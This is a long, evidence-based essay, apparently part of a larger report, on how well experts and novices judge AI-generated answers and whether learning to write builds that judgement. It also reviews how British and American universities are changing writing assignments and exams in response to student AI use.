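A simple model shows why scores for answering questions don't translate directly into accuracy at judging AI answers. Suppose a judge answers each question alone and accepts the AI's answer only if the two match. Suppose also that the AI is right half the time and that all mistakes fall evenly among the three wrong options. A judge with the experts' 65% success rate would then judge the AI correctly 77% of the time, and one with the non-experts' 34% would do so 56% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 31 points to 21. GPQA therefore shows that experts know far more, which should help them judge AI output, but it doesn't measure how much it helps.

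### How well experts find errors

Experts vary widely in how well they catch AI errors. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled correct and flawed solutions in several fields and measured how well experts could tell them apart. Programmers deciding whether a short program solved a problem were right 98% of the time. Code suits this kind of checking because a programmer can look for an input that makes the program fail.

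Clinicians judging GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions were right only 58% of the time. They accepted 92% of the correct answers but rejected only 44% of the incorrect ones. The researchers had mostly picked questions that the model got wrong, so 160 of the 222 answers were incorrect, and someone who rejected every answer would have scored 72%. The clinicians could search online and typically spent about half an hour on each question. But most of them practised in Britain and the questions came from an American exam, so the result may understate how well the specialists best suited to the questions could do.

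Experts also struggled to explain what was wrong with an argument that reached the right conclusion. In one test, AI-written explanations gave the correct verdict on a program but for faulty reasons. A programmer's account of the fault matched the reference account only 26% of the time, though some mismatches may have arisen because the same fault can reasonably be described in several ways. The result still matters for reviewing research, where reviewers can miss a bad argument because its conclusion is correct.

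*EduPanel* (2026) reports a similar weakness among experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. A novice who objected to a random 10% of assessments would catch 10% of the errors, so expertise could add at most 34 percentage points on this task. The experts also seldom acted on their doubts, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

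Knowing a subject doesn't guarantee good checking habits. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten experts testing an AI research assistant set out to check whether its citations were correct, though others found wrong citations by accident.

### What students find and miss

Studies of students show what less experienced people miss, but not how much more experts would catch. Talkington and Molzahn (2025) describe in *VArsity* an exam question from their power-engineering course at Georgia Tech, which asked students to find, explain and correct the errors in a design by ChatGPT o1. The design was meant to offset a load's changing reactive power, which flows back and forth in a circuit without doing useful work.

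ChatGPT's design fully cancelled the reactive power only when the load was at either end of its range, leaving a mismatch of up to 48 units in between. Moving the two points of exact cancellation inward would have cut the largest mismatch to 24. ChatGPT's answer also contained a wrong figure for the mismatch under its own design and a false claim that no better design was possible.

Of the 30 students, 11 found all three errors, 5 found two, 7 found one and 7 found none. The students knew that ChatGPT's answer contained errors, which people checking AI output at work usually don't. One student solved the problem independently first but reached the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, which made the answer seem right, and the student didn't know how to continue.

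About eighteen months earlier, 21 of 28 students on the same course had found all or nearly all of the errors in a GPT-4 answer, which contained almost a dozen, many of them obvious. The comparison suggests that a class that can catch a weaker model's errors may struggle to catch a stronger model's. It is weak evidence of any change in the students' skill, because both the problem and the model had changed. No practising engineers took either test, so it is unclear whether the gap between students and experts also widened.

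*Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) is a larger study but provides even less evidence about accuracy. It analysed journals in which 145 first-year software-engineering students at the University of Sydney recorded their use of AI. The students rated 82.2% of 962 AI responses "perfect" and only five as containing major errors. The researchers did not establish how many responses contained errors, so the students may have judged very well or missed a great deal. Students also had a reason to be lenient, because anyone who reported a flaw had to describe what they did about it.

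In 74.4% of the 172 cases in which the students reported stepping in to correct the AI, the response didn't suit the project, for example because it was too generic. Only 16.9% involved a factual, logical or technical error. First-year students can probably tell that a response doesn't suit their project long before they can spot a subtle technical mistake.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) offers firmer evidence that novices miss problems, because the researchers controlled the AI's behaviour. They asked 24 novices to fix faulty machine-learning programs using two chatbots, one that endorsed users' misconceptions and one that corrected them. Participants performed worse with the first, but 71% noticed no difference between the two. The experiment included no experts, who might have noticed the difference or might have had too few misconceptions for the first chatbot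 to endorse.

### Is the experts' judgement only taste?

One objection to the prose study is that trained readers have different tastes, not better judgement. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) make the most detailed case for this view in *The Reader is the Metric*. They analysed the ratings that 101 readers gave to 1,471 stories and estimated which features mattered to each reader. Most non-experts gave weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while most experts gave more weight to the development of a theme, variety of expression and the story's emotional course. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) found a similar division between literary experts and casual readers of very short stories in Spanish.

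Marco and colleagues conclude that what counts as good writing depends on the reader. However, they combined five earlier datasets, each with largely one kind of reader. The experts and non-experts were therefore mostly judging different stories, which may explain some of the difference in their judgments. Even so, the objection largely holds for literary quality, because no independent fact makes the trained readers right. A company that wants its chatbot to write stories the public enjoys has good reason to have members of the public judge them.

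The objection is weaker for translation, where a text has to be faithful to its source. In 2018, researchers claimed that machine translation had reached human quality, based on ratings from bilingual crowd workers. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) questioned how much those raters knew about translation and repeated the evaluation with professional translators and untrained bilinguals.

Earlier evidence suggested that the choice of rater mattered. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a comparison covering 11 languages in which crowd workers rated machine translations higher than professionals did for both fluency and adequacy (how well a translation preserves the meaning). The crowd workers also made very few corrections. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) notes that replacing crowd ratings with trained experts'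 detailed error-marking substantially changes which translation systems rank highest. Experts can still be too harsh, but whether a translation has changed a sentence's meaning isn't a matter of taste.

Disagreement between experts does not prove that they are only expressing taste. For part of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues had experts check AI-written arguments sentence by sentence for claims that were illogical, untrue or misleading. Two experts checked each sentence about surgery or Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar, and three lawyers checked each sentence about law.

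| Subject | Sentences | No expert objected | One objected | Two or more objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 268 | 119 | 45 | 104 |
| Evidence law | 254 | 104 | 58 | 92 |
| Lojban | 1,938 | 528 | 308 | 1,102 |
| Surgery | 2,383 | 1,306 | 479 | 598 |

In surgery, at least one expert objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 56% of these. The counts give a κ of 0.56 for surgery and 0.65 for Lojban. Trained readers' agreement about prose was in a similar range, at 0.41 and then 0.67. These comparisons are rough because κ depends partly on how common flaws are, but they show that experts can disagree often even where each claim is true or false. A study that scored novices against a single expert would therefore count some of the expert's mistakes as the novices' mistakes.

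### Where the gap is large, small or unmeasured

Experts do much better than novices when they answer hard specialist questions themselves, and when they judge prose by ordinary chatbots, if trained readers' judgments are the standard. The gap is much smaller for prose by models fine-tuned on an author's books, at least in how often each group prefers the AI's work. It can't be large where experts catch few errors, as with the mistakes planted in the teaching assessments.

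For most factual and technical work, nobody has properly measured how much better experts are than novices at judging AI output. *FindTheFlaws* tested no non-experts, and the studies of students tested no experts. Comparing their results wouldn't measure the difference, because the power-engineering students and the clinicians faced different errors by different models. A proper test would give experts and novices the same AI answers, time and tools, without revealing how many answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues' material would suit such a test, although current models make fewer and subtler errors than the models that produced it.

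The spread among novices could matter as much as the average gap between novices and experts. Eleven of the power-engineering students found every error and seven found none, though they had all taken the same course. An organisation that tested people on real AI errors could find good evaluators it would miss if it hired by qualification. There could then be more capable evaluators than recognised experts, though the organisation would need experts to write the test.

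## Does learning to write teach people to judge writing?

The worry about education depends on the assumption that people learn to judge a kind of work largely by doing it, so that practice explains much of the difference between good and poor judges. In many subjects, doing the work means writing. The assumption is plausible, but most experiments on writing measure what students know afterwards or how well they write, and very few measure how well students judge someone else's text.

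### Knowing what good work is, and applying it

*Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence* (Bearman, Tai and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory from Tai and others' earlier *Developing evaluative judgement* that to judge work well, a person must understand what makes work good and apply that understanding to a particular piece. A student may know that a historical argument needs reliable evidence but fail to apply this to the flat-Earth essay, accepting it because it cites several books without asking whether the books support it.

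Bearman and colleagues also argue that judgement is specific to a subject. A programmer judges code by whether it meets its requirements and how efficient and elegant it is, while a philosopher judges an essay by the originality of its argument and how it handles objections. Irving and Askell ask whether judgement carries over between subjects, and if Bearman and colleagues are right, it mostly doesn't. Their paper is conceptual, though, and doesn't measure transfer.

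According to the same paper, beginners tend to work through a list of criteria, whereas experts increasingly judge a piece as a whole and often can't say exactly how. Written guidelines for evaluators can therefore pass on only part of what an expert knows. The rest has to come from experience, and the dispute is over what kind.

*Developing evaluative judgement* recommends five teaching practices: self-assessment, peer assessment, feedback, rubrics (lists of marking criteria) and exemplars (sample pieces of work). Writing is not one of the five. Self-assessment does require students to produce work of their own, but peer assessment and exemplars rely on other people's writing. The theory behind evaluative judgement therefore gives little support to the idea that writing alone is enough to teach people to judge writing.

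Bearman and colleagues apply the theory to AI with the example of someone asking for a sonnet for a co-worker's birthday. The AI can get the rhyme and metre right, but the person has to decide whether the poem works. Academic answers are riskier because they can look relevant while being biased, out of date or too generic.

The paper warns against assuming that students who use AI learn to judge it. A student who accepts a plausible but false answer has made a judgement, but learns nothing from it unless something later reveals the mistake. The paper suggests that students check AI text against reliable sources, compare it with their own attempts, and compare their verdicts with those of teachers or other students. It also foresees students asking AI to do the judging for them, in which case they would get no practice at judging either.

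### How writing could train a judge

Suppose a student is writing an essay on why Columbus struggled to find backers, and two books disagree about whether scholars of the time thought the Earth was flat. Someone reading for pleasure could ignore the disagreement, but the student has to decide which book to trust before finishing the paragraph.

The student chooses wrongly and writes that Columbus's critics expected him to sail off the edge of the Earth. Two paragraphs later, the student has to explain why the same critics argued about the distance to Asia. The two claims conflict, and the student sees that an idea that had seemed obviously right is wrong. The student rewrites the passage, compares the two versions as an evaluator would, and keeps the better one. Finally, a teacher points out a weakness the student had missed. Without that feedback, the student could go on practising a mistaken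 idea of what a good essay is.

Almost everything useful in this story is an act of judgement made while writing. A student checking someone else's essay could weigh the same two books, find the same contradiction and get the same comment from the teacher. If students learn by making these judgements, writing is only one way to give them practice.

Writing may still teach people what an argument needs, because they have to supply every part of it themselves. This should make it easier to notice when something is missing from a finished text. Writers may also run into their own misconceptions, which are the errors they would be most likely to accept from an AI system.

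But students' own drafts prepare them poorly in another respect. A beginner's weak draft usually looks weak, whereas AI errors tend to come in fluent, well-organised prose. Students who mostly see their own mistakes get little practice at telling whether polished writing is sound.

### What experiments on writing have measured

The best evidence on the benefits of writing concerns "writing to learn", in which students write about a subject to understand it. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined the results of 56 experiments. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), a review of that analysis, reports that the experiments involved 6,235 school pupils. About three-quarters of the experiments compared lessons with and without writing, and the rest compared more writing with less.

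The researchers expressed the benefit as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, it is

g = (average score with writing − average score without) / standard deviation of scores

The average effect size was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.41. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil who wrote did better than about 62% of those who didn't. The benefit was similar in science, mathematics and social studies. Clearing House Unterricht lists a higher average of 0.42 for the seven studies in which pupils wrote arguments, but the interval is 0.17 to 0.67, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

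The tests covered recall, comprehension and application of what the pupils had studied, so the results support the worry about education only indirectly. An evaluator needs subject knowledge to recognise the flat-Earth myth, and writing helps people acquire such knowledge. The tests don't show whether writing also makes people better at applying that knowledge to other people's texts.

The size of the benefit also depends on what pupils would otherwise have done. In one of the experiments, 73 tenth-grade biology students wrote a textbook article for younger pupils. Half then wrote a newspaper article on the same topic, while the others spent the time on tasks such as worksheets or copying from the board. Eight weeks later, those who had written the newspaper article were 1.09 standard deviations ahead. That is a very large effect, but it comes from only four classes, and copying from the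 board is an undemanding alternative. *The impact of writing on academic performance for medical students* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which writing summaries improved comprehension no more than rereading the text did.

Losing even an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations could greatly reduce the number of experts. In the earlier example of a million graduates, a fall of that size in everyone's judging skill would cut the number from about 22,800 to 10,700. This assumes that judging skill would fall as much as subject knowledge. The experiments tested particular lessons, so they don't show what years without writing would do.

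### Students who had written the same kind of paper

Evidence about judging gives less support to the idea that learning to write teaches it. *Student Evaluative Judgements of Writing and Artificial Intelligence* (Eaton, Harris and Vearncombe, 2025) studied 35 undergraduates who had passed a first-year writing course at a Canadian university, most of them six to twelve months earlier. In the course, students wrote a genre analysis, an essay on how a particular community uses a kind of writing. The researchers asked 33 of the 35 to criticise a draft of such an essay and plan its revision.

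Some groups received a draft written mostly by ChatGPT 3.5, and others received one that Eaton had written without AI. Both drafts moved abruptly between topics and had deeper faults. They never placed the writing they analysed within a community, as the assignment required, and their sources didn't belong to the same scholarly debate.

The students were good at improving structure. They suggested clearer topic sentences, better links between paragraphs and a more consistent central argument, often using terms from the course. But only five of the 33 students noticed that the draft did not fulfil the assignment, and most never looked at the printed instructions and marking criteria in front of them. Their 36 comments about sources were mainly about fitting quotations into the text or checking a single claim, and only one student saw that the sources were incompatible.

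The students did no better with the human draft, so the problem was not specific to AI text. They had all completed the assignment themselves, so unfamiliarity with it can't have been the cause either. Writing one such essay was evidently not enough for most of them to notice that another had failed.

The study provides less evidence about how much the course helped, because it had no comparison group of students who hadn't taken it. Those students might have done even worse. The students worked in seven groups and could talk to each other, so their 33 results were not independent. Asking them to plan a revision may also have encouraged them to accept the draft's ideas and improve the presentation. People asked to judge whether an essay is good might question its ideas more.

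Eaton and colleagues suspect that peer feedback in the course was part of the problem, because students had practised helping classmates develop ideas but seldom had to question those ideas. *Applying Criteria to Examples or Learning by Comparison* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2018) cites studies that found similar habits, in which students giving peer feedback concentrated more on form than content and praised work more than teachers did. Students seem to get better at judging whatever their practice and feedback draw their attention to, so a writing course that mainly corrects structure would produce people who can judge structure.

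### Learning to judge without producing

Many good editors have never published a novel, and some film critics have never directed a film. These examples count against the strongest version of the worry, that nobody can judge work they couldn't produce. But they don't show that people can learn to judge writing without doing any, because critics and editors write a great deal, even if they don't write novels or screenplays. We also hear mainly about the good ones, not about people who tried to learn criticism the same way and failed.

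Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of literary prose doesn't settle the question either. Its trained readers were accomplished writers, but students in creative-writing programmes usually also spend many hours criticising each other's drafts. Their skill at judging prose could have come from the writing, the criticism or the talent that got them admitted.

Medicine provides a cleaner example of people learning to judge something by looking at examples, without learning to make it. Bouwer and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Kok and colleagues in which some medical students compared X-rays of diseased patients with normal X-rays. They later did better on a diagnosis test than students who had studied only images of disease. But each image had a known diagnosis to learn from, and fuzzy tasks often have no known answer.

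A 2015 experiment by Lin-Siegler and colleagues, which Bouwer and colleagues also describe, comes closer to testing how well pupils judge prose. Some sixth-grade pupils read both good and bad stories, while others read only good ones. Those who read both later wrote better stories and more accurately identified what needed improving in their own. The experiment is among the few studies to test judgement after the teaching had ended. But both groups learned from examples, so it shows the value of seeing bad work alongside good and doesn't compare reading with writing.

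Bouwer and colleagues ran an experiment with 40 business students in Belgium, who spent half an hour judging essays by the previous year's students. Half scored each essay against a list of criteria. The rest saw two essays at a time and picked the better one, much as evaluators do when they compare AI answers. The two groups' evaluations were similar, with a correlation of 0.87.

The method did change what students criticised. Among students comparing pairs of essays, about 76% of critical comments dealt with content and structure and 13% with grammar, against 57% and 32% among those using the list. Comparing whole essays apparently kept students' attention on the larger faults. But the content and structure category doesn't separate the two, and Eaton and colleagues' students already judged structure well.

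All 40 students then wrote an essay, and nine assessors compared the essays in pairs. Bouwer and colleagues turned these choices into scores using the formula that developers use for reward models. The average score was 0.62 higher for students who had practised comparing, so a typical essay from this group would win about 65% of comparisons with a typical essay from the other group. With only 20 students in each group, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The study had no group that wrote without first judging examples, and the researchers didn't test whether the students' judgement had improved.

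Judging at least allows a lot of practice in a short time. Bouwer and colleagues' students took 2.9 minutes on average to make each comparison, so they could have made about 30 in the 90 minutes allowed for writing one essay. But making 30 quick judgments may teach less than writing one carefully argued essay, especially if nobody tells the students which judgments were wrong. Some of the students complained that they had no such guidance.

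Studying examples can also teach people what a good text should contain. In *Learning from Compa(i)ring Exemplars*, Mombaers et al. found that 77 eleventh-grade students knew more about argumentative texts after studying examples. Comparing texts did not seem to help more than studying them one at a time. But evaluative judgement also requires applying this knowledge, and Eaton and colleagues' students show that people can have much of it and still not apply it.

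Sport allows a rough comparison between judges who have performed a task and judges who haven't. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* describes a study in which 35 gymnastics judges scored videos of vaults. Judges who had performed vaults themselves looked more at the gymnasts' legs than judges who had not. But the judges with higher-level licences, who scored more accurately, looked more at the head and arms. Having performed a task may therefore change what judges notice without being the main reason some judge better.

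*Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists’ Gaze Location and Kinematics Data* found no average difference in accuracy between figure-skating judges and skaters scoring double-axel jumps. All of them had performed the jump, so the result doesn't show how well people who hadn't would judge it. Essays are also so unlike vaults and jumps that evidence from sport can only suggest hypotheses to test about writing.

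### Courses that teach people to judge AI

Teachers have begun to use AI's mistakes as teaching material. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built chatbots. When a learner gave the chatbot unclear or contradictory instructions, the software secretly rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong. Learners could have a second AI model fact-check a reply, or compare two models' answers.

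The researchers studied how the learners designed chatbots and what they thought made a chatbot trustworthy, but did not test whether the learners became better at spotting errors. Some younger learners deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what the learners intended. Planting errors in a lesson may therefore do little to improve learners' judgement unless someone also teaches them why accuracy matters.

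University students did a similar exercise in a course called "AI and Writing", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Writing with AI demands more thought from students, not less, study finds* (July 2026). Emily Dux Speltz of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and Abram Anders of Iowa State University studied 38 students who took the course in 2023 or 2024. To learn that fluent writing can be untrue, the students had to make an AI system produce false but convincing text, such as an invented event with invented sources.

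Anders and Dux Speltz argue that working with AI shifts a writer's effort towards planning, evaluating, revising and deciding what to delegate. One journalism student noticed that ChatGPT's opening sentences for news stories broke the rules for writing them. The student then explained the rules to ChatGPT, asked it to comment on an opening, and got more useful feedback.

That example suggests that using AI can require judgement, but the student could correct ChatGPT only because they already knew how a news story should open. Most students on the course had also done much of their schooling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they had years of experience writing without AI, which future students may lack.

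The evidence comes from the students' own reflections on their work. These can show what the students found difficult, but people often feel they have learned more than a test would show. The researchers don't claim that the course improved anyone's writing, and they call for more research on whether the changes last.

Other proposals would make judging central to a degree. Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, argues that programming courses should stop treating a working program as sufficient evidence of learning, since AI can produce one for a student who doesn't understand it. Students would have to explain, check, modify and take responsibility for the program. A teacher might ask for a change weeks later, when a student who had relied on AI could no longer depend on the original conversation with the AI.

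Mahmoud also wants students to see several kinds of AI output, including work that is subtly wrong, work that suits a different situation, and work that reaches the right result for the wrong reason. Students who see only obvious errors may learn to trust everything else. Mahmoud would have students check the output using tests, specifications and measurements rather than rely on how convincing it seems.

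Mahmoud's proposal adds criticism to students' work but keeps some assignments in which they can't use AI, because they need basic skills to judge what it produces. Hyland, in *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*, suggests a similar mixture for writing, in which students compare texts and revise AI drafts. Students who revise a draft don't have to start from nothing, but they still have to produce something better than what they were given.

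None of these four works tested whether students later became better at judging AI output. Lin-Siegler and colleagues measured how well learners later judged their own stories, and Kok and colleagues measured how well they judged medical images. These findings from neighbouring fields give some reason to hope that teaching judgement directly would help. Nobody has yet shown that it helps people find errors in AI text, or that it works better than teaching them to write.

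### An experiment that would separate the two views

Giving AI to some students and not others can't by itself show whether learning to write teaches people to judge writing, because AI changes both how much students write and how much they judge. Researchers would have to vary the two separately.

Researchers could randomly assign students to four groups that study the same subject for the same number of hours. The first group would write essays without AI and receive feedback on them. The second would write nothing, but would criticise essays by people and AI systems and then find out which faults they had missed. The third would divide its time between writing and criticising. The fourth would only read and discuss the material. Comparing the others with this group would show whether either kind of practice helped.

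Some months later, all the students would look for errors in the same AI-written essays on topics they had not practised. Some essays would be sound, and the students would not know how many errors to expect. The researchers would count false alarms as well as missed errors, because a student could avoid missing any errors by objecting to everything. The essays would contain different kinds of fault, particularly missing evidence or arguments, which experience of writing might help most in detecting. A separate test of subject knowledge would show whether the writers did better only because they had learned more history. If so, other ways of teaching history might work just as well.

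Long follow-ups of this sort are feasible. *Enhancing students' critical thinking skills* describes an experiment in which researchers taught 170 students to avoid biased reasoning, then tested them immediately, after three weeks and after nine months. Different groups studied correct examples, studied faulty ones, compared the two or solved practice problems. The tests measured the students' own reasoning, but researchers could use the same timetable to test how well students judge AI text.

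The experiment would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 15.7 / d² people in each. Detecting a difference of 0.30, the average benefit in the writing-to-learn studies, would take about 175 students per group. But that benefit came mainly from comparing writing with no writing, and the difference between two good ways of teaching is probably smaller. If it were 0.15, each group would need about 700 students, and more if the researchers assigned whole classes to each group instead of individual students.

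If the critics judged writing as well as the writers did, universities could make up for lost writing practice by teaching criticism, and the second claim in the chain would fail for that subject. If the writers did clearly better, students would need to keep writing without AI even if they never had to write at work. If the mixed group did best, a course that dropped either activity would produce weaker judges.

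Even then, the result would apply only to people who had already learned to write at school. It could show whether another year of essays improves their judgement, but not whether someone who had barely written anything could become a good judge of writing. Testing that would take a many-year experiment with children, and no school could reasonably prevent a randomly chosen group of them from learning to write.

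## How have schools and universities changed writing and assessment?

Students practise writing and criticism only if their courses still require it, whichever of the two does more to build judgement. The third claim in the chain was that AI reduces how much of this work students do. Whether it does depends on how much they hand over to AI and how schools and universities respond.

### What students hand over

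Almost all British undergraduates now use AI for assessed work, but far fewer let it write the work for them. For *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025. They found that 94% had used AI to help with assessed work, up from 53% two years earlier. The uses varied widely:

| Use of AI in assessed work | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
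|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 58% | 61% |
| Summarising an article | 47% | 49% |
| Suggesting ideas for research | 40% | 40% |
| Structuring the student's thoughts | 39% | 39% |
| Generating text that the student then edited | 25% | 25% |
| Putting AI text directly into the work | 8% | 12% |

The researchers asked what students had ever done, so someone who once pasted in a paragraph counts the same as someone who submits only AI text. On a further option, 17% said they had generated text and edited it with a digital tool. Students could choose several answers, so the share who had put AI text into their work in at least one of these three ways is between 25% and 54%.

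Students can also lose practice when they write every sentence themselves but use AI for other parts of the work. A student who asks for a summary of an article doesn't have to decide which parts matter, and one who asks for a structure doesn't have to work out which points depend on others. Evaluators need both skills, and these uses are much more common than pasting AI text into an essay. Asking for an explanation of a difficult concept is less worrying, because the student still has to write the whole essay.

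Guidance may affect how students use AI. *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint* (Petrova, 2026) describes research on college writing classes that allowed AI and taught students how to use it. The students mostly used it for brainstorming and research. They may not be typical of students working alone the night before a deadline. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told a university committee that this was when they felt most tempted to let AI do their thinking.

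### Why the 9% figure for cheating is out of date

The largest study of undergraduates' AI use found much less cheating than the British figures might suggest. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues published it in *Science* in May 2026, using answers from more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities. According to an interview with Chirikov by Kapoor, a writer at Berkeley, about two-thirds of the students had used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users, or about 6% of all the students, had cheated with it.

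The students answered in spring 2024, and Chirikov told Kapoor that the survey already feels like it is "from a past life". The models were weaker then and fewer students used them. Even then, the figure was probably too low. The researchers asked about cheating indirectly to make honest answers easier, but students could report it only if they recognised that their course didn't allow what they had done.

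Among students who used AI daily, 26% had cheated, compared with 7% of those who used it monthly. If these were the only two groups, increasing the share of daily users from 10% to 50% would raise the overall cheating rate from about 9% to 16.5%, even if the rate within each group stayed the same. Those rates might change, however, because students who are inclined to cheat may use AI more often, as Chirikov points out. New daily users might therefore cheat less than the early ones.

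Data on schools can be just as old. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of 4,354 students at six American high schools, but the students answered it about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared, around the same time as Chirikov's undergraduates.

### What England's regulator found

Between June and September 2026, the Office for Students, which regulates English universities, studied how they were responding to AI. It worked with Advance HE, which aims to improve university teaching, and the researchers held round tables, workshops and interviews with more than 300 people. *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector* (McVitty, 2026) reports that 91 of the participants were students or student representatives, and that the full group came from at least 127 institutions. These conversations can show what problems universities face, but not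 how common each problem is.

The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without having the knowledge the work is meant to test. AI detectors don't identify such work reliably, and universities usually can't be sure whether a student followed the rules. The regulator adds that this weakens students' incentive to learn. That matters more than the fairness of grades for how many people will be able to evaluate AI output.

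Some coverage overstated the findings. Goodman's (2026) article was headlined *Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess*, but according to *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (Rust, 2026), the phrase "close to impossible" came from a single participant.

Goodman notes that humanities and social science degrees rely heavily on long essays and coursework, so these subjects could lose the most writing. Arts and humanities students are also the most sceptical of AI's work. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, only 25% of them thought that AI content would get a good grade in their subject, against 42% of all students. They may be right, or they may be overlooking how well AI now writes.

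The regulator now expects universities to show that their assessments measure what students themselves know and can do. It advises that secure assessment (exams, orals or supervised tasks that exclude or control AI use) "will often be the most effective" way to do this. Universities may still set work that allows AI if they design it carefully. According to McVitty, the accompanying guidance says universities should also develop students' AI literacy and oversee any use of AI in giving feedback. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reports that universities could face sanctions if they fall short.

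McVitty finds most of this hard to dispute but fairly obvious, and argues that universities with little money need more help with how to do it.

Many universities had already changed their assessments. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 65% of students agreed that their assessment had changed a lot in response to AI, up from 56% a year earlier. This doesn't measure how much less students write, because a student might agree whether the university had replaced essays with exams or only rewritten its rules on AI. The end of pandemic restrictions also explains some of the return to exam halls, since many universities had replaced exams with 24-hour papers that students completed at home.

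### What MIT's committee found

A committee of students, faculty and staff at MIT reached similar conclusions in a report dated 13 August 2026. It found that AI can produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs and code. It also reported falling attendance at office hours and less participation in online discussions, along with anecdotal evidence of a decline in study groups.

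The MIT committee warns of "cognitive surrender", in which students turn to AI at the first hint of struggle. Its report uses the phrase once, taking it from another paper, and does not measure how often this happens. The committee's survey found that large fractions of students used AI for coding, searching, summarising and revising their writing, while fewer used it to write text from scratch. That matches the British pattern, although only 12% of the people MIT invited responded.

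The committee was concerned to hear from some instructors that they were considering using AI agents instead of undergraduates as research assistants. About 93% of MIT's undergraduates take part in its research programme, where they learn how researchers choose questions and interpret mistakes. An instructor who uses an agent may get the work done sooner, but a student misses an early chance to learn how to judge research.

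The committee also asks whether most students still need to be able to write complex programs by hand. A department that decided they don't would be deliberately giving students less practice, and would need another way to teach them to recognise a bad program.

### Exams, and the case against them

Supervised exams give students a reason to learn the material, which coursework may no longer do. Wonkhe (2026), a British higher-education news site, quotes a biomedical science undergraduate who uses AI differently for each. Before an exam, the student asks AI to explain the material, argues with it and has it set quizzes until the student can manage alone. For coursework, the student says, "I just want it to help me get the thing finished." One student's account can't show how common this is, but it describes the change in incentives that the regulator has in mind.

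Exams give students little practice in revising, though. Students write quickly, rarely have time to rethink an argument, and usually don't return to their answers afterward. In an exam, the student who wrote the Columbus essay might not have noticed its contradiction until time was up.

Replacing an essay with an exam increases students' total writing practice if enough of them would have handed the essay to AI. Suppose that students who do the essay themselves spend 20 hours writing and revising it, those who hand it over spend none, and every student spends five hours writing practice answers for an exam. The exam then produces more practice only if more than three-quarters of students would have handed over the essay. The actual share appears to be well below that, since at most 54% of students in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey reported ever putting AI text into their work, though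 some may not have admitted it.

If an exam replaced the essay, students who would have written it themselves would each lose 15 hours of practice, and they are probably more likely than the others to become experts. But students who would have had AI write it would at least have to learn the subject, and evaluators need that knowledge too.

Critics of the regulator's advice object mainly to what exams measure. Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, argues in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'* (2026) that in-person assessment would test students' skills poorly. Chirikov told Kapoor that timed assessments test only a narrow set of skills, and that people learn partly by going back and forth over a piece of work. MIT's committee fears that weighting exams more heavily will give students less reason to work hard on long,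 difficult assignments. It adds that quick, high-stakes tests send the wrong signal to students who should be learning to create and recognise careful work.

Rust defends the regulator but shares some of these worries. He points out that the regulator's report uses the word "traditional" only once, when it mentions a University of Melbourne list of secure assessments that includes practical tasks as well as closed-book exams. Rust argues that universities should not abandon coursework, which helps students improve as well as being used to grade them.

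The regulator had anticipated much of this. In a blog post also called *Making AI work for students*, Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), who work for the Office for Students and Advance HE, list exams, presentations, performances and practical assessments as ways to assess students without AI. They write that universities are best placed to decide what suits their own students, and that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation.

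This answers the charge that the regulator wants exams everywhere, but universities that are short of money may still choose exams without being told to. One invigilator can watch a hundred students sit an exam, while most of the alternatives take staff time for each student.

Supervising students remotely is cheaper than finding rooms for them, but MIT's committee found that software for locking down students' computers during tests was unreliable and felt like surveillance. The committee prefers in-person exams. The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* notes that the EU's AI Act classes systems that monitor students during tests as high-risk. The Act's requirement for competent overseers will therefore apply to European universities that use these systems.

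### Talking to students and reading their drafts

Universities can keep the long essay by adding an oral defence, in which students answer questions in person about what they wrote at home. MIT's committee recommends pairing out-of-class assignments with such conversations, as well as oral exams.

Answering questions about an essay gives students practice in critique, because they have to explain why they trusted one source over another or respond to an objection. But a student could have AI write the essay and then study it until they could defend it. They would learn something about the subject and perhaps about the argument's weak points, but would get no practice in drafting or revising.

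Preparing to speak can at least expose how little a student has learned. Wonkhe quotes an art and design research student who couldn't remember the script of a presentation, or even its topic, and realised this was because they had relied on ChatGPT.

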